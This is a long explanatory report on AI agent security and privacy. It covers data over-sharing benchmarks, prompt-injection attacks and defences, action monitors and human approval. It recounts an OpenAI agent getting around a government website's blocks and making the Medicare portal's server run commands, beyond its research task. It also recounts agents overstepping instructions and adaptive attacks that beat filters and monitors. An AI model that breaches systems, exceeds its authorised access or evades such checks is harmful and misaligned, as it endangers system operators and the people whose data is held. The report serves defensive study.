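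Eight defences based on warnings, markers or extra instructions hardly helped. The best cut the attack's success rate on AgentDriver from 86.3% to 78.7%. These defences mostly look for hostile text from outside, while the agents treat their own library as trustworthy. Checking who wrote each function and refusing any that the manufacturer hasn't signed would address the cause more directly, but Long and Li didn't test that.

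The two systems differ a lot from a commercial robotaxi. AgentDriver's agents are versions of GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, and Long and Li rebuilt AgentThink as a team of agents for the experiment. The tests used only recordings of 20-second drives in Boston and Singapore, so neither system drove a real car and other drivers could not react. A real attacker would also have to get the false entries into the car's software, for example by compromising a supplier, and someone who could do that might have simpler ways to cause harm.

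### Many miles, few known attacks

The best-known deception of working robotaxis used only traffic cones. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco put them on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars, which then stopped and stayed where they were. Causing a stop is much easier than causing a crash, because the cars are designed to stop when they are unsure. The jams in San Francisco and Wuhan show how disruptive it could be if someone stopped many cars at once.

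Waymo's 271 million miles are strong evidence about ordinary driving, because the cars repeatedly met careless drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, but weak evidence about attacks, because hardly anyone may have tried one. The attack experiments used recordings, simulations, small robots, test vehicles or ordinary cars with driver assistance. To show how a robotaxi would cope with attacks, a company would have to let outside testers attack one on a closed track and publish the numbers of attempts and successes.

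## What personal data do agents expose?

AI agents often expose personal data even when nobody attacks them, because they use more information than a task needs. In tests, they have mentioned private appointments in messages to colleagues and given shops facts about a user that had nothing to do with the purchase. Companies also reuse data that people gave them for something else. The main US health-privacy law doesn't cover many of the services that people can connect to their medical records.

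Data can escape by five routes:

- *Over-sharing:* the agent passes on more than the task needs.
- *Extraction:* an attacker gets the agent to disclose something.
- *Memory:* the agent carries a fact from one setting into another.
- *Reuse:* the agent's provider or its partners keep the data and use it for another purpose.
- *Inference:* the agent, or someone watching it, works out a sensitive fact from ordinary ones.

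### A pharmacy order and an insurance quote

A pharmacy needs to know the name of a customer's medicine, but an employer usually doesn't. An agent therefore can't rely on a fixed list of secret facts to decide what to share. In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed judging a disclosure by the norms of the setting in which the person gave the data, a test called *contextual integrity*. *Need to Know* (2026) lists the five things that matter: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes).

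Suppose a woman's agent orders her epilepsy medicine from an online pharmacy. Two months later, she asks the same agent for car insurance quotes.

| | Pharmacy order | Insurance quote |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Her agent | Her agent |
| Recipient | Pharmacy | Price-comparison site |
| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Type of information | Name of the medicine | Name of the medicine |
| Transmission principle | Needed to fill the order | Only what the form lawfully asks for |

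If the form has no health questions, the agent shouldn't mention the medicine, but any of the five routes could reveal it. The agent might find the pharmacy's receipt while looking for her address and mention it in a box for "other information", or the site might contain a hidden instruction to disclose her recent purchases. The agent might also recall the order from memory without opening the receipt. The pharmacy might have sold the data to a broker, or the site might guess her condition from the agent's click on an article about driving with epilepsy.

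Keeping a driver's epilepsy medicine secret can also harm her. If an insurer lawfully asks about conditions that affect driving, hiding the epilepsy could invalidate her policy, so the agent should ask her how to answer. If she has a seizure at the wheel, the car's assistant should tell the ambulance crew about the medicine.

The theory of contextual integrity works well in healthcare because most people know what a pharmacist and an insurer should each be told. Norms are less clear for an agent that works across a dozen services at once. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report that experts disagree about whether to adapt the theory to agents or replace it.

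### Over-sharing without an attacker

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague a list of office supplies. Each agent received the contents of a user's messages, calendar, to-do list and other apps. Each request had a list of items the reply had to include and a list of items it had to leave out. A reply counted as a leak if it contained even one forbidden item.

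The agents leaked in 67.9% of cases on average, and 12 of the 15 leaked more than half the time. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Included everything needed | Leaked | Refused | Leaked when it didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 64.1% | 82.9% | 2.6% | 85.1% |
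| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

The last column corrects for refusals by showing *L*/(1 − *R*), where *L* is the share of all cases with a leak and *R* is the share the agent refused. GPT-5.4 leaked only slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.7 overall, largely because it refused so many requests. When it attempted a task, it leaked more than twice as often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at including what the user needed but the worst at leaving out the rest, so a company that chose an agent only for its usefulness could easily pick one that leaks often.

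A search program generated the scenarios and kept those in which other models had completed the task and leaked data, so these rates don't predict how often agents leak in daily use. The tested models are also several generations old. The large differences between agents are more informative than the average.

Goel and Gurevych also had agents operate the apps on screen. When asked to send a friend the remaining items on a to-do list, Claude Opus 4.7 sent all 12, including items about a vet, a plumber and an outside business contact. The researchers counted four of them as leaks. Some users might consider it correct to send all 12, so these results depend heavily on the researchers' view of what is appropriate to share.

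Claude Opus 4.7 leaked personal data in 6 of the 14 on-screen runs where it produced a message or other output, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 8 of 10. Both models leaked more often than in the main test, but the samples are tiny, and one Qwen model leaked far less on screen than in the main test.

Instructing agents to first name the recipient and the norms for what that person should receive reduced leaks from 51.7% to 16.2% of attempted tasks, averaged over three models. The share of replies that included everything needed rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. The models could apparently identify much of what was appropriate but didn't apply it unprompted. Similarly, other models followed false medical notes that they could reject when asked to check them separately.

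An agent can also over-share through the data it sends to its tools, before it writes any reply. A user who reads only the final message would not see these disclosures. *ToolMinimize* (2026) found that each tool call carried 5.88 sensitive items on average, about 3.7 of them unnecessary. Agents included health details even in travel, workplace and financial queries.

### What a shop learns from clicks

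Shopping agents can also reveal facts about a user without typing them. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 180 shopping tasks on the live Amazon and eBay sites. Each request mixed useful facts with irrelevant ones. For example, a user looking for cheap glucose test strips might also mention a divorce. The agent can't buy the strips without revealing diabetes, but it has no reason to reveal the divorce.

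An agent could reveal a user's divorce by searching for strips "for recently divorced women", or by clicking on a filter or product that refers to divorce. The researchers ran every task with two agent frameworks and three OpenAI models, for 1,080 runs. Agents revealed irrelevant facts five times as often through clicks, scrolling and other navigation as through typed text. Agents built on GPT-4o revealed such facts explicitly 1,151 times on Amazon alone.

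The problem was especially bad on Amazon when the background information came as an email. This suggests a risk for people who connect a mailbox to a shopping agent such as Muse or a Dot, because a mailbox contains many facts unrelated to the purchase. Shops record clicks and searches to personalise pages and target adverts, so they may keep this data long after the agent has finished.

The count may be too high, because the AI judge saw the user's private facts and the agent's stated next goal. A shop sees only the clicks and might not realise what they imply. The models were also old, and the researchers deliberately filled the requests with irrelevant details.

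Unlike in Goel and Gurevych's test, instructions to the agent didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. Removing the irrelevant facts before the agent started worked better, because an agent can't reveal a divorce it doesn't know about. The irrelevant facts had apparently also distracted the agent from shopping, since removing them raised the share of successful tasks by up to 17.9%.

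### Extraction, memory and inference

In the tests described earlier, attackers extracted personal data from both shopping and medical agents. Another agent with a plausible reason to ask may also request such data. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) studies conversations in which one agent seeks private information from another. In one type of scenario, the agent asking would be entitled to the information in a different context, but not in this conversation. For example, a pharmacist may need to know about a customer's medicine at work, but not while buying the customer's used car. An agent that checks only who is asking would wrongly share the information.

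*Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents become more likely to disclose sensitive facts after seeing other agents do so. If shops, banks and users all send agents to the same marketplace, testing each agent alone could miss this effect.

An agent is most useful when it remembers things, but memory makes it harder to keep data from one setting out of another. Jenkins and colleagues point out that the longer an agent stores a fact, the weaker the fact's link to the purpose the user shared it for. Deleting the original message may not remove the information if the agent has already used it to write a summary or learn a preference.

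Even a failed task can leave data behind. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends its user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and books at another. The first restaurant still has the address. Withdrawing consent halfway through a task may not remove the data either, since other companies and agents may already have copies.

Agents and people who observe them can infer sensitive facts from harmless data. An agent that often reads messages aloud may infer that its user has poor eyesight. Someone who sees when a pet-care agent schedules deliveries may be able to tell when the house is empty. A filter for medical terms or home addresses wouldn't catch either case. These are the experts' hypothetical examples, and they don't show how often such inferences are correct.

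### Health records outside health-privacy law

More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, according to OpenAI figures cited in Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data*. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets people in the US connect their medical records and health apps. It said at launch that it wouldn't use conversations in ChatGPT Health to train its main models, and that health memories wouldn't carry over into ordinary chats. That separation follows the idea of contextual integrity, but it is OpenAI's promise about its own product.

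The main US health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), protects data according to who holds it. It covers health insurers, most clinics and pharmacies, and companies that handle records for them. It generally doesn't cover a company that patients choose on their own, even if it holds a copy of the same record.

| Who holds the data | Does HIPAA normally apply? |
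|---|---|
| A hospital, or a pharmacy filling a prescription | Yes |
| An AI company processing records for a hospital | Yes |
| One Medical's assistant, used as part of a patient's care | Yes |
| ChatGPT or another consumer assistant that a patient connects to their records | No |
| A fitness or period-tracking app the user chose | No |
| An online shop that sells a pregnancy test | No |

A patient who connects a record to an assistant can therefore move it out of HIPAA's protection, perhaps without noticing. Other laws may still apply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that break their privacy promises, and some states have their own health-data laws.

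Companies can reuse such data for advertising. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the drug-discount service GoodRx had done so by sharing information about users' medicines and health conditions with Facebook, Google and others, despite promising not to. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. No AI agent was involved, but a consumer assistant with access to prescriptions would hold the same kind of data.

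### Cars that report on their drivers

Drivers' data has already reached insurers, much as in the invented case. The FTC alleged that General Motors (GM) collected drivers' precise locations, as often as every three seconds, along with records of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. GM sold the data to consumer reporting agencies, and insurers used the agencies' reports to set prices and refuse cover. The FTC also said that GM's sign-up process was misleading and that many drivers didn't know they had enrolled.

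In January 2026 the FTC finalised an order that bans GM from giving consumer reporting agencies location and driving data for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' clear consent before collecting such data, with some exceptions such as emergencies. In March 2025 California's privacy regulator fined Honda $632,500, partly for demanding more personal information than necessary from people who wanted to stop it selling their data.

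Cars also record sound and images. In 2023 Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared private images and videos from customers' car cameras between 2019 and 2022. Also in 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over US government claims that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings too long and failed to delete some data when parents asked. The Alexa case was about the home, but BMW's new assistant uses Alexa+ technology, and a car's microphones can pick up passengers who may not have agreed to be recorded.

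These cases concern how companies and their staff handled personal data, not disclosures by an AI agent, so testing an agent's replies wouldn't reveal these problems. Through assistants such as Rivian's, carmakers may also be able to collect messages and calendars.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026) that OpenAI researchers had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine. The site repeatedly blocked the agent, but the agent found a way around the blocks.

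The agent got into a portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June (19 June in Australia). According to OpenAI's later email to the agency, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through its public interface. The agent read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

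OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't tell Services Australia until 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach happened. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw the message the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach about nine days after the email.

Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable" and criticised the delay and the use of a public inbox. His deputy, Richard Marles, told reporters that the impact was "relatively minor" because the portal held aggregated statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The government's review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of disclosure inadequate. It concluded that the breach mattered more for what it revealed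 about Australia's preparedness than for its immediate effects.

OpenAI's agents also breached two state bodies, Victoria's health department and the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales. The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that the company waited because it wanted to give a full account, but that it conceded it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The company has since blocked live internet access in the research environments involved.

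On the evidence so far, the Medicare breach exposed no personal data, but only because of what the portal contained. The agent's task was harmless, and nobody had told it to attack anything. If the same flaw had been in a system with patient records, the agent might have read those too.

### What experts and internet users worry about

Jenkins and colleagues brought 30 experts from universities, companies and governments to a three-day workshop in Valencia in March 2026. The experts' concerns fell into four groups: who is responsible for an agent, what users can meaningfully consent to, whose interests it serves, and what happens when it fails. They doubted that asking for consent at every step would work, because people would learn to click "yes" as they do with cookie banners. They also warned that the logs needed to investigate an agent's mistakes could expose intimate data.

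*Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,514 Reddit posts about the risks of healthcare AI to see what people discuss unprompted. The posts came from 14 medical communities between January 2020 and March 2026. The most common topics were human oversight (31.6%) and safety (about 29%). Only 1.7% of posts concerned personally identifiable information, and about 0.5% concerned sharing data with third parties.

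Those last two figures probably understate how important privacy is to users. The broader categories of data collection, use and retention together account for 35% of posts, though many of these concern how companies train medical AI. GPT-4o assigned most of the labels, and the researchers found it accurate when they checked. The posts cover healthcare AI in general, and only 0.24% are specifically about the security of agents and their workflows.

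The workshop collected invited experts' judgements, and the Reddit study counted what people chose to write about, so neither measures how often harm occurs. People can post about a chatbot's bad advice because they saw it, but someone whose insurance costs more because of leaked data may never find out why.

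## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and by how much?

Safeguards that limit what an agent can do have generally worked better in tests than those that rely on a model to recognise an attack. Human approval is weaker than it looks, because people approve most requests, including many dangerous ones. Even under strict limits, an agent can still choose the wrong action from those it is allowed to take.

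### What six cybersecurity agencies recommend

On 1 May 2026, six government agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, according to CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved. The guidance, available from the Australian Signals Directorate, sorts the risks of agents into five groups:

- *Privilege:* the agent has more access than its task needs. In one scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, and can then change contracts and approve payments.
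- *Design and configuration:* developers set the system up insecurely, for example by checking permissions only when it starts.
- *Behaviour:* the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it. An agent told to keep a server running might block security updates to avoid restarts.
- *Structure:* an error in one agent or tool spreads to others that trust its output.
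- *Accountability:* nobody can work out which part of the system caused an action.

The agencies recommend giving each agent only the access it needs, with credentials (digital keys) that expire when the job ends. They say a person should approve high-impact actions, and the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions count as high-impact. They also recommend detailed logs and a way to reverse an agent's changes. They advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" until standards mature.

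Companies have gone well beyond the guidance. One Medical's assistant uses medical records, Dots can read email and make purchases, and Utah's pilots are meant to let AI systems prescribe without advance review. The guidance isn't binding, and it gives no figures for how much each control reduces the risk. The table compares the main safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it misses | Main cost |
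|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to resist injection | Most familiar attacks | New attacks by persistent attackers | Repeated work for each new model |
| Filters | Obvious planted commands | Plausible false statements | False alarms and delay |
| Least privilege | Actions outside the task | Wrong actions within the task | Setup, and tasks the agent can no longer do |
| Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions | Planted text that adds a new step | False information that changes a result | A less flexible agent |
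| Deterministic checks | Actions that break a rule | Harmful actions that the rules allow | Writing rules and exceptions |
| Human approval | Errors that the person notices | Errors that look routine | Time and attention |
| Records for undoing actions | Lasting damage to files, orders and settings | Leaks and injuries | Storage and extra personal data |

### When attackers adapt to the defence

A defence that stops nearly every attack on a fixed list can still fail against attacks adapted to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Attack success rates for most of the defences were originally reported as near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against one specially trained model, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The adapted attacks beat three filters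 more than 90% of the time and a fourth 71% of the time.

The attackers had advantages that a stranger writing a product review would lack, such as seeing a filter's confidence score after each attempt. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, but newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test of recent models at Google DeepMind. Sixteen AI agents, organised in eight teams, shared notes while they searched for text that would make a model call an unrelated tool. In one of the 100 scenarios, the agents had to trick a model that was booking a tutoring session into logging someone's blood pressure. They had up to 320 attempts per scenario.

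| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted for 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted for all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

These results are for attackers running on Gemini 4 Argon. When the attackers ran on the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon still resisted at least 99% of scenarios after 150 attempts. A company that tested only with the weaker attacker could easily have concluded that the problem was solved. Attackers also did better when they could learn across scenarios. When the strongest attacker started with no stock of strategies, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 35% of scenarios, but only 5% if the attacker could carry lessons from one scenario to the next.

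The rates probably overstate the risk in a complete product, because the researchers switched off the defences outside the Gemini models. The planted requests were also harmless, and a model might be more likely to refuse a request to send money. Even so, Kurakin and colleagues conclude that training the model shouldn't be the only defence.

### Filters for text and actions

Ordinary code can be a strong filter when developers know exactly what it should block. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds and eventually defeated every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. Application code that checked each reply before the user received it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check can look for a known password, but developers can't list every wording that would reveal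 a user's divorce.

Some filters check an agent's actions instead of the text it reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews actions proposed by Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the files and web pages the agent has read, so an attacker can't use text in those files and pages to instruct it directly.

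The first stage of the review is quick and strict, and the second looks more carefully at anything the first flags. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 actions from ordinary use and 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

| Version | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

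The second stage makes the check far less annoying but lets more bad actions through. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

Anthropic has since improved the check. It now misses 7% of attacks written by the safety company Apollo Research, down from 12%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a separate test of prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded with the check on. Without it, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the test was too easy to show how much the check adds.

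### Limiting what an agent can reach

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs for its current task. A clinic's software might give its agent a key that opens one patient's chart for ten minutes. A thief who steals the key an hour later can't use it, but someone who hijacks the agent during those ten minutes can still misuse the chart. Tight limits also make an agent less useful. A shopping agent without access to its user's email can't find the receipt for a refund.

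Another approach is to decide on the agent's steps before it reads anything written by a stranger. A system called CaMeL works roughly this way. It derives the steps from the user's request, treats whatever it retrieves as data, and tracks where each piece of data may go. If the user wants a well-reviewed kettle, a review can affect which kettle scores best, but it can't add a step that buys something else. CaMeL completed most tasks in a standard test, though fewer than a less restricted agent. The approach suits a fixed task such as buying a kettle much better than a request to "deal with my inbox", where the user wants the agent to follow instructions in emails.

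Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, measured the effect of a redesign based on similar principles in healthcare. The study used TRiSM (Trust, Risk and Security Management), a framework from the research company Gartner. In the original system, one agent with access to every tool wrote medical reports. Kearns divided the work among several agents, limited each one's data and tools, moved prompt assembly to the server, and added an input filter. Both versions ran on five small models with invented patient records.

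| Attack | Original system | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks through the knowledge base | 31% | 10% |
| All attacks through a text field in the patient's record | 42% | 25% |
| Goals outside the report, such as leaking data or misusing a tool | 21.7% | 2.5% |
| False diagnosis through a text field | 76.7% | 73.3% |

The last two rows regroup attacks from the first two. The redesign stopped nearly every attack that needed a tool or record the agent no longer had, and no attack on the redesigned agent disclosed a patient's record. The redesign did little to stop attempts to plant a false diagnosis in a text field, because the agent needed no extra access to write one. Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed the Covid-19 result.

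Report accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, so the safeguards didn't reduce quality. Reports took about 5 to 72 seconds longer, depending on the model and type of report. For four of the five models, the cost per report rose by no more than 20%.

Kearns can't say which changes helped most. The input filter accounts for at most 6 of the 43 attacks that failed only after the redesign, and the list of permitted tools accounts for another 6. Nobody adapted the attacks to the new defences, so a determined attacker might do better. Kearns suggests using ordinary code to copy test results into the report after the model has finished writing, but hasn't tested this. The defence that checks medical notes against a patient's findings addresses the same gap.

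Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, proposes a more extensive design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. It has four layers:

1. A sandbox isolates each agent from the rest of the computer.
2. A separate program holds the credentials, so the agent can use a service without seeing its key.
3. Network rules let the agent contact only approved addresses.
4. Labels mark which text comes from untrusted sources.

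The measured results are much more modest than the design. An automated audit found four serious faults, including 12 keys exposed in one agent's settings, and fixed them the same day. Six of the nine machines had no findings above low severity. But Maiti calls the full design a "migration target" and reports no attack success rates. The claim that it covers nine of 11 known kinds of attack comes from matching defences to attacks without testing them. All nine agents had received rules for handling untrusted text, but those rules belong to the fourth layer, which Maiti considers the most brittle.

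### A spending cap, a dose limit and a speed limit

Some harmful actions look fine when checked one at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Planted text makes the agent copy raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, but sending the file breaks the user's rule.

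One safeguard against this is a rule-based monitor that tracks which data went into each file. In 120 runs with planted attacks, it cut the share that ended in an unsafe action from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, and from 48.3% to 5.8% for another. The first agent still completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104 without the monitor. Attacks adapted to the monitor in advance raised the share of unsafe runs to 10%. The monitor also needs complete records. When some were missing, it blocked so much that the agent completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks.

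Simpler checks put a number on the worst permitted action. The table gives an invented example from each sector.

| Limit | Action it blocks | Wrong action it allows |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per purchase | Ordering a $900 television | Buying a worse $60 kettle because of a planted review |
| Maximum daily dose of a drug | Prescribing ten times the normal dose | Prescribing a normal dose to a patient who is allergic to it |
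| 80 km/h on this road | Driving at 120 km/h | Driving at 40 km/h because of a false memory of a fault |

Ordinary code enforces these limits, so an attacker can't bypass them by manipulating the agent, as long as the limits and the code are correct. But the limits don't ensure that a permitted action is the right one. Payment mandates have the same gap, as does the vehicle safety check that approved needlessly low speeds.

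A limit on each action also doesn't limit the total. With a $100 cap on each purchase, 20 purchases could still cost $2,000. A daily cap of $100 would prevent this, but it would also block a legitimate order for $150. Similarly, two drugs can each be within their dose limits and still be dangerous together.

Upper limits also miss harmful omissions, because an agent that fails to order a drug the patient needs does not exceed any maximum dose. To catch more wrong choices, a check needs reliable information from another source, such as the patient's allergy list, the car's diagnostic system or the user's original request.

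### What people see before they approve

The information in an approval request makes a big difference. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers decide on 960 proposed actions, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four versions of the approval screen.

| What the person saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
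| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the overall consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The best screen more than halved unsafe approvals compared with the short description, but took about twice as long. Stating the consequence seemed to help more than showing the full log alone, but with only 20 people per version, that difference could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions. They might do worse in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are rarer and people may be less alert.

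*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a similar problem in everyday tasks. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

When people had to approve or reject each action, they blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. For another group, an AI model decided which actions needed approval. It flagged all seven unrequested actions, but people still approved 46% of them. Some approvals may have been sensible, since a user might welcome an unrequested call to confirm a flight.

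Letting people set rules in advance didn't help. A third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed the decision. After adjustment, the share of unrequested actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that decided on each action individually. Yan recruited some extra people only for the rules group, so the comparison wasn't fully randomised.

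### What happens after fifty requests

People pay less attention to permission requests as they receive more of them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of these requests. Most are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people have stopped reading them. To test whether they had, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers programming tasks and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command.

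Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check caught 937 of the same commands (89%).

Requiring both checks would have helped very little compared with using the automated check alone. The people caught only six commands that the automated check had allowed, so the two checks together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, which is half a percentage point more. Adding the human check would also have caused more than a thousand interruptions.

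Anthropic sells Claude Code and also developed the check. The testers weren't protecting their own work, and a pharmacist may well be more careful with a patient's prescription than they were. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. An automated reviewer isn't always a good substitute, because it can miss the same problems as the agent, as the manager agent in Project Vend did.

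Some users stop reviewing agents' actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the action would do, for example because it gave only the name of a script.

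*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than growing trust. An agent that learns to ask less often because its user always clicks "yes" could therefore be responding to fatigue. A better approach is to request approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, and to explain the consequences.

### Undoing an agent's actions

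Reversible actions need less checking beforehand. If an agent overwrites a file, software that keeps earlier versions can restore one. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether an action can be undone, so that users can focus on the ones that can't.

A short delay can make some actions reversible. For example, a shop could hold a large order for an hour so the customer can cancel it.

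Undoing an action also depends on somebody noticing the mistake in time. Suppose an agent places 100 wrong orders, customers notice 80 before the return period ends, and the shop can refund 90% of those. The shop then refunds 72 orders, and customers lose money on the other 28.

The records must also be protected from the agent. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to do both, so it installs the update and deletes the evidence in the logs. The agencies recommend storing logs where agents can't change them and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

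## How much testing is enough before an agent acts alone?

How many tests an agent needs depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Simple statistics give a minimum for accidental errors, but for rare and serious harms that minimum is often too large to reach before release. The same statistics are of very little use for judging the risk from attackers. Companies therefore also have to limit what the agent can do and watch it closely once it is in use.

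### From risk analysis to retesting

Engineers usually gather evidence in stages. For a shop's refund agent, the stages might be:

1. *Risk analysis:* the shop states what the agent is for, such as refunds of up to $50, and lists what could go wrong.
2. *Simulation:* the agent handles invented or past requests in a copy of the shop's systems, where mistakes cost nothing.
3. *Red-teaming:* testers deliberately try to make the system fail. They attack its tools, memory and login checks as well as the model.
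4. *Supervised release:* the agent handles real requests, but an employee approves each refund.
5. *Monitoring:* once the agent works alone, the shop checks a sample of refunds and looks for unusual patterns.
6. *Incident reporting:* staff record failures and near misses, and tell the people affected.
7. *Retesting:* the shop repeats the tests when the model, tools or instructions change.

Utah's prescription pilots are a form of supervised release. *Securing Agentic AI*, a discussion paper from Singapore, describes a common version in which an agent can only read data at first, then gains narrow powers, such as opening support tickets, once it has proved reliable. This limits the damage from early mistakes, but months of reading data reliably are weak evidence of how an agent will behave once it can change things.

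Near misses matter because they can reveal a fault before anyone gets hurt, as when Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses.

### A worked example from NVIDIA

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) applies much of this process to the AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches documents and the web and writes a report. The researchers work for the security company Lakera and the chipmaker NVIDIA, which makes AI-Q.

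The testers began with AI-Q's intended use. Research on treating cystic fibrosis was in scope, for example, and research on making methamphetamine was not. They also considered which tools AI-Q has and the worst thing it could do with them. From this they developed 22 scenarios, including one where a planted document gets a phishing link into the final report. They wrote 21 attacks for each scenario and ran every attack five times, for a total of 2,310 runs.

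If a tester plants a hostile document and nothing happens, the model may have resisted it, or the search tool may never have found it. Ghosh and colleagues separated these possibilities by inserting hostile text directly into the search results, then scoring its effect from 0 to 1 at three later points. The method shows which part of the system stops an attack, but it doesn't measure how often a real attacker would get a document into the search results.

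The average score for attacks in search results fell from 0.38 in the first summary to 0.17 in the final report, while the average for attacks typed by the user rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44. The later steps therefore gave some protection, but only against attacks in search results. At least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios.

The researchers then added defences and tested again. New instructions for the last step roughly halved the scores in the scenarios they targeted, but at least one attack still succeeded in each scenario. In a separate test with 2,200 harmful requests, a small filter model and stricter instructions cut the success rate from 24.0% to 3.7%, so about 80 requests still succeeded.

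Once the agent is in use, the framework calls for software that compares the agent's steps with the expected ones and alerts a person when the risk passes a threshold. Ghosh and colleagues describe this monitoring but report no results from live use. AI-Q is also an easy case, because it follows a fixed sequence of steps and its search tools can't change anything. An agent that chooses its own steps and can spend money has many more ways to fail.

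### What a clean result proves

Suppose an agent has handled *n* cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

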